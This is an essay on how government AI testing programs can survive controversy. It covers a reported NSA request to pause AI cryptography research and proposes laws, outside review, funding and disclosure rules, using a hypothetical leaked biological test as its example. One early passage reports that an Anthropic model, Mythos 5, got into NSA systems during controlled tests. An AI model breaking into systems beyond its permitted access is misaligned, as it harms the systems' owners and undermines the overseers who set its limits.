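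An evaluation's findings can also provoke opposition. The market's critics objected to the project before it had produced any prices. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos 5 got into NSA systems during controlled tests, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which drew on a report in The Economist. Unofficial sources said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem and disable the model for a time, and that the company refused. The government then restricted access. Some analysts attributed the restrictions partly to the government's political quarrel with Anthropic.

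If those accounts are right, a company that cooperates with government testers risks losing the right to sell its product. Dozens of security leaders warned that the restrictions could weaken American defenses. One of them, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the restrictions set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

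The security agencies' interest in the findings is the main reason to expect evaluations to last. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA obtained exceptions to use versions of Mythos while the Pentagon was still in a dispute with Anthropic. In the earlier cases, the best predictor of a program's outcome was whether it had organized beneficiaries, and few beneficiaries are as powerful as the NSA. But intelligence agencies can use findings that are never published. After 2003 they kept John Poindexter's search tools and dropped the privacy research, so they may not defend the parts of an evaluation program that matter most to the public.

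### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA may also want to stop some tests. On December 3, 2026, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. The NSA also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

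Anthropic had published some of its work in this field. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, but neither affected any system in use. The government was more worried about unpublished results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

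The government was not funding this research, so it had no contract to terminate or grant to suspend. But it could pressure the companies in other ways. In June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The companies also knew what had happened to Anthropic that month, so they had good reason to take a request seriously.

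It is unclear whether they paused. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to, but that some may not have. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not mention a request or announce a pause. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

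They also explained that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release. So if the report is accurate, the NSA asked two companies to suspend a dangerous-capability evaluation. On December 8 the agency denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

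The flu researchers who stopped their work in 2012 announced their pause publicly, so other scientists could argue about when it should end. Outsiders can't do this when a request to pause is private. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cited, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that a delay would not stop adversaries from making them.

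Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is sound for a flaw that has always existed and that others are looking for. It is weaker for the methods and models that find such flaws, because a thief could use them against many systems, and a pause would at least limit how much there was to steal. Better security around the research would address the same danger without delaying the defenders.

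### What to arrange before a controversy

Congress could write the testing program into law, since agencies created by statute have tended to last longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends a five-year authorization for a much larger US testing center with its own budget line. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lower running cost is several times the current center's budget.

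A useful law would require particular kinds of testing and regular publication of the results. A law that only named the office would not have kept the US center publishing reports, and congressional authorization did not save Minerva. A more detailed law has drawbacks, because Congress could write in restrictions as well as duties, and the law would be slow to change when the technology does.

A second funder would help if the first withdrew. After Congress closed Poindexter's office, some of its research continued with money from the intelligence agencies. But a president can stop funding from two executive-branch agencies with one order, as the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding showed. Money from outside government would be safer from such an order. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a foundation linked to NIST could supplement a low appropriation. If AI companies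 were the donors, though, they would be paying for tests of their own products.

Independent experts should review risky tests before the public hears about them. DARPA set up oversight boards for Total Information Awareness only after the public started asking questions, so the boards looked like damage control. Review did little to protect the earlier programs from cancellation, so its main benefit may be better tests. For example, *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, estimated that the human participants in one comparison had two to ten times the resources of the model, which could make the model look less capable than it was.

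The main problems with review are delay and secrecy. A 90-day review like the new pathogen board's would be too slow for a test that has to finish before a model's release. Reviewers could instead approve a type of test in advance and look again only when testers want to do something riskier. Reviewers would also need access to secret material, and many of the people who understand it have worked for AI companies.

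The program also needs a public description written with a hostile reader in mind. It should include the worst-sounding true fact, so that nobody can later claim to have exposed it. For a biological-risk program, the description might read: "We pay volunteers to attempt tasks related to biological weapons, some with help from AI. We use harmless substitutes, and we tell the company what it needs to fix." Someone who had tried to write such a description of the Policy Analysis Market would probably have noticed the contract on Yasser Arafat's assassination.

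A frank description may attract attention that the program would otherwise escape. NIMD, which resembled Total Information Awareness, survived partly because few people had heard of it. Relying on obscurity is risky for an AI testing program, because company staff, contractors and volunteers know about the tests and any of them might talk. A euphemistic description would be worse than none if it misled people, as the false account of who was paying for Project Camelot did.

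The riskiest tests should have their own contracts and staff, so that officials can suspend one without stopping the rest. Separate projects helped DARPA preserve some of the work of Poindexter's office. But separation also makes it easy for officials to cancel the most sensitive test, which may be the one that matters most. Separate staffs cost more and make it harder for biological and cyber specialists to learn from each other.

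None of the earlier programs had a protected right to publish, so the evidence for such a right is indirect. The halt to the US center's reports suggests that freedom to publish is not enough. A law could require a public summary within, say, six months of each test, unless a named official told Congress in writing why it should stay secret. The law could also let the center withhold anything that would help an attacker.

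According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd, the NSA director decides when to share the government's classified cyber assessments with AI developers and researchers, so such a law would take away some of the agency's control. It might also discourage companies from taking part, because the tests are voluntary and published results could bring them bad publicity. Giving a company time to fix its model before publication would reduce that problem but not remove it.

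Finally, the government should pay for safeguards along with the tests, including ways to contain a model during testing, protect it from theft and fix the faults that testers find. The Federation of American Scientists proposes combining evaluation with research on reliability and security, and keeping the most sensitive models on computers cut off from outside networks. It argues that without such a facility, the center could not safely hold a company's full model, which would severely limit its tests.

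Total Information Awareness lost its privacy research even though that work was part of the same project as the database tools, so funding safeguards and tools together is not enough to protect the safeguards. Congress could prevent such a loss by barring any agency from using the tools without the safeguards. This rule would slow down urgent tests, and an agency might comply on paper with a weak safeguard.

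### A leaked biological test

Suppose the government is testing a company's unreleased AI model. Volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with harmless materials, and half of the volunteers can use the model. That half does noticeably better, and the company begins to strengthen the model's safeguards. Then someone leaks a slide from the study, and a newspaper runs it under the headline "Government paid volunteers to practice making bioweapons with AI". The headline doesn't mention that the materials were harmless or that the company is already fixing the model.

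The table compares two likely courses of events.

| Time after the leak | Without the arrangements | With the arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The center will not comment, and the official responsible for it learns of the study from the news | The center points to its published description, and the reviewers confirm that they approved the study |
| First week | The official stops all biological testing | The director suspends this study and continues the others |
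| Three months | A security agency quietly takes over the work | The reviewers publish their findings, and the study resumes, changes or ends |
| One year | The public does not know whether the company fixed the model | A public summary describes the problem in general terms and what the company did about it |

The encryption scare shows why what agencies say on the first day matters. On December 2, the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be accelerated immediately, and the same day it and other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged that week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. A US official ended up assuring the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. The lack of detail left room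 for increasingly dire speculation online, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026). A center that refused to comment on a biological test would probably face the same problem.

In the simple model of blame, the arrangements also work better together. As before, suppose the official expects 0.5 units of credit from the program and loses 1 unit for each day of controversy. With no preparation, the controversy lasts five days and he drops the program. Now suppose that prepared answers shorten it to two days, and that he would lose 2 units by dropping the program because he would have to explain himself to a committee that wrote it into law. He defends the program, because 0.5 + 2 is more than 2. Neither change would be enough alone, because 0.5 is less than 2 with only the prepared answers, and 2.5 is less than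 5 with only the committee.

These numbers are invented. The better course could still go wrong. If the leak revealed that a volunteer had been hurt, or that the center had lied about the materials, the published description would make things worse. The company might withdraw from voluntary testing because of the publicity. A president who opposed the tests could still order the center to stop any work the law did not require. The arrangements would help most in the case described here, where the study was defensible and officials needed a few days to explain it.

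### Should evaluations be protected at all?

A program could survive in secret but lose most of its value to the public. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Such tests may well prevent harm, since a company can fix a fault without telling anyone else. But outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Hospitals, banks and other governments also don't receive warnings they could use.

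A smaller program that can publish its results would sometimes be better than a larger one that can't. At a minimum, the public should know that a test took place, what kind of danger it was about and whether the company dealt with the problem. The government can usually disclose that much without helping an attacker, though it may need to wait until the fault is fixed.

A program's survival is also weak evidence of its merit, since all these arrangements would protect a bad program as well as a good one. A testing center with a statute, several funders and supporters in Congress could keep running tests that no longer measure anything, particularly since models so quickly become too capable for some tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Government Accountability Office assess the center after three years and that the National Academies study the quality of its science.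 Congress could also decide in advance what would count as failure. It might, for instance, end a line of testing if companies never changed a model because of the results, or if their own tests always found the same faults first.

The earlier cases may be a poor guide to AI because there were only thirteen decisions, and most concerned research that no large industry cared about. AI companies have far more money and influence than the market's designers or the universities that defended Minerva, and they could become the program's strongest supporters or opponents. A clear public description, outside review and secure computers would be worth having even if the history is misleading, because they make the tests safer and easier to judge. The case for extra funders and a protective statute depends much more on whether that history is a good guide.
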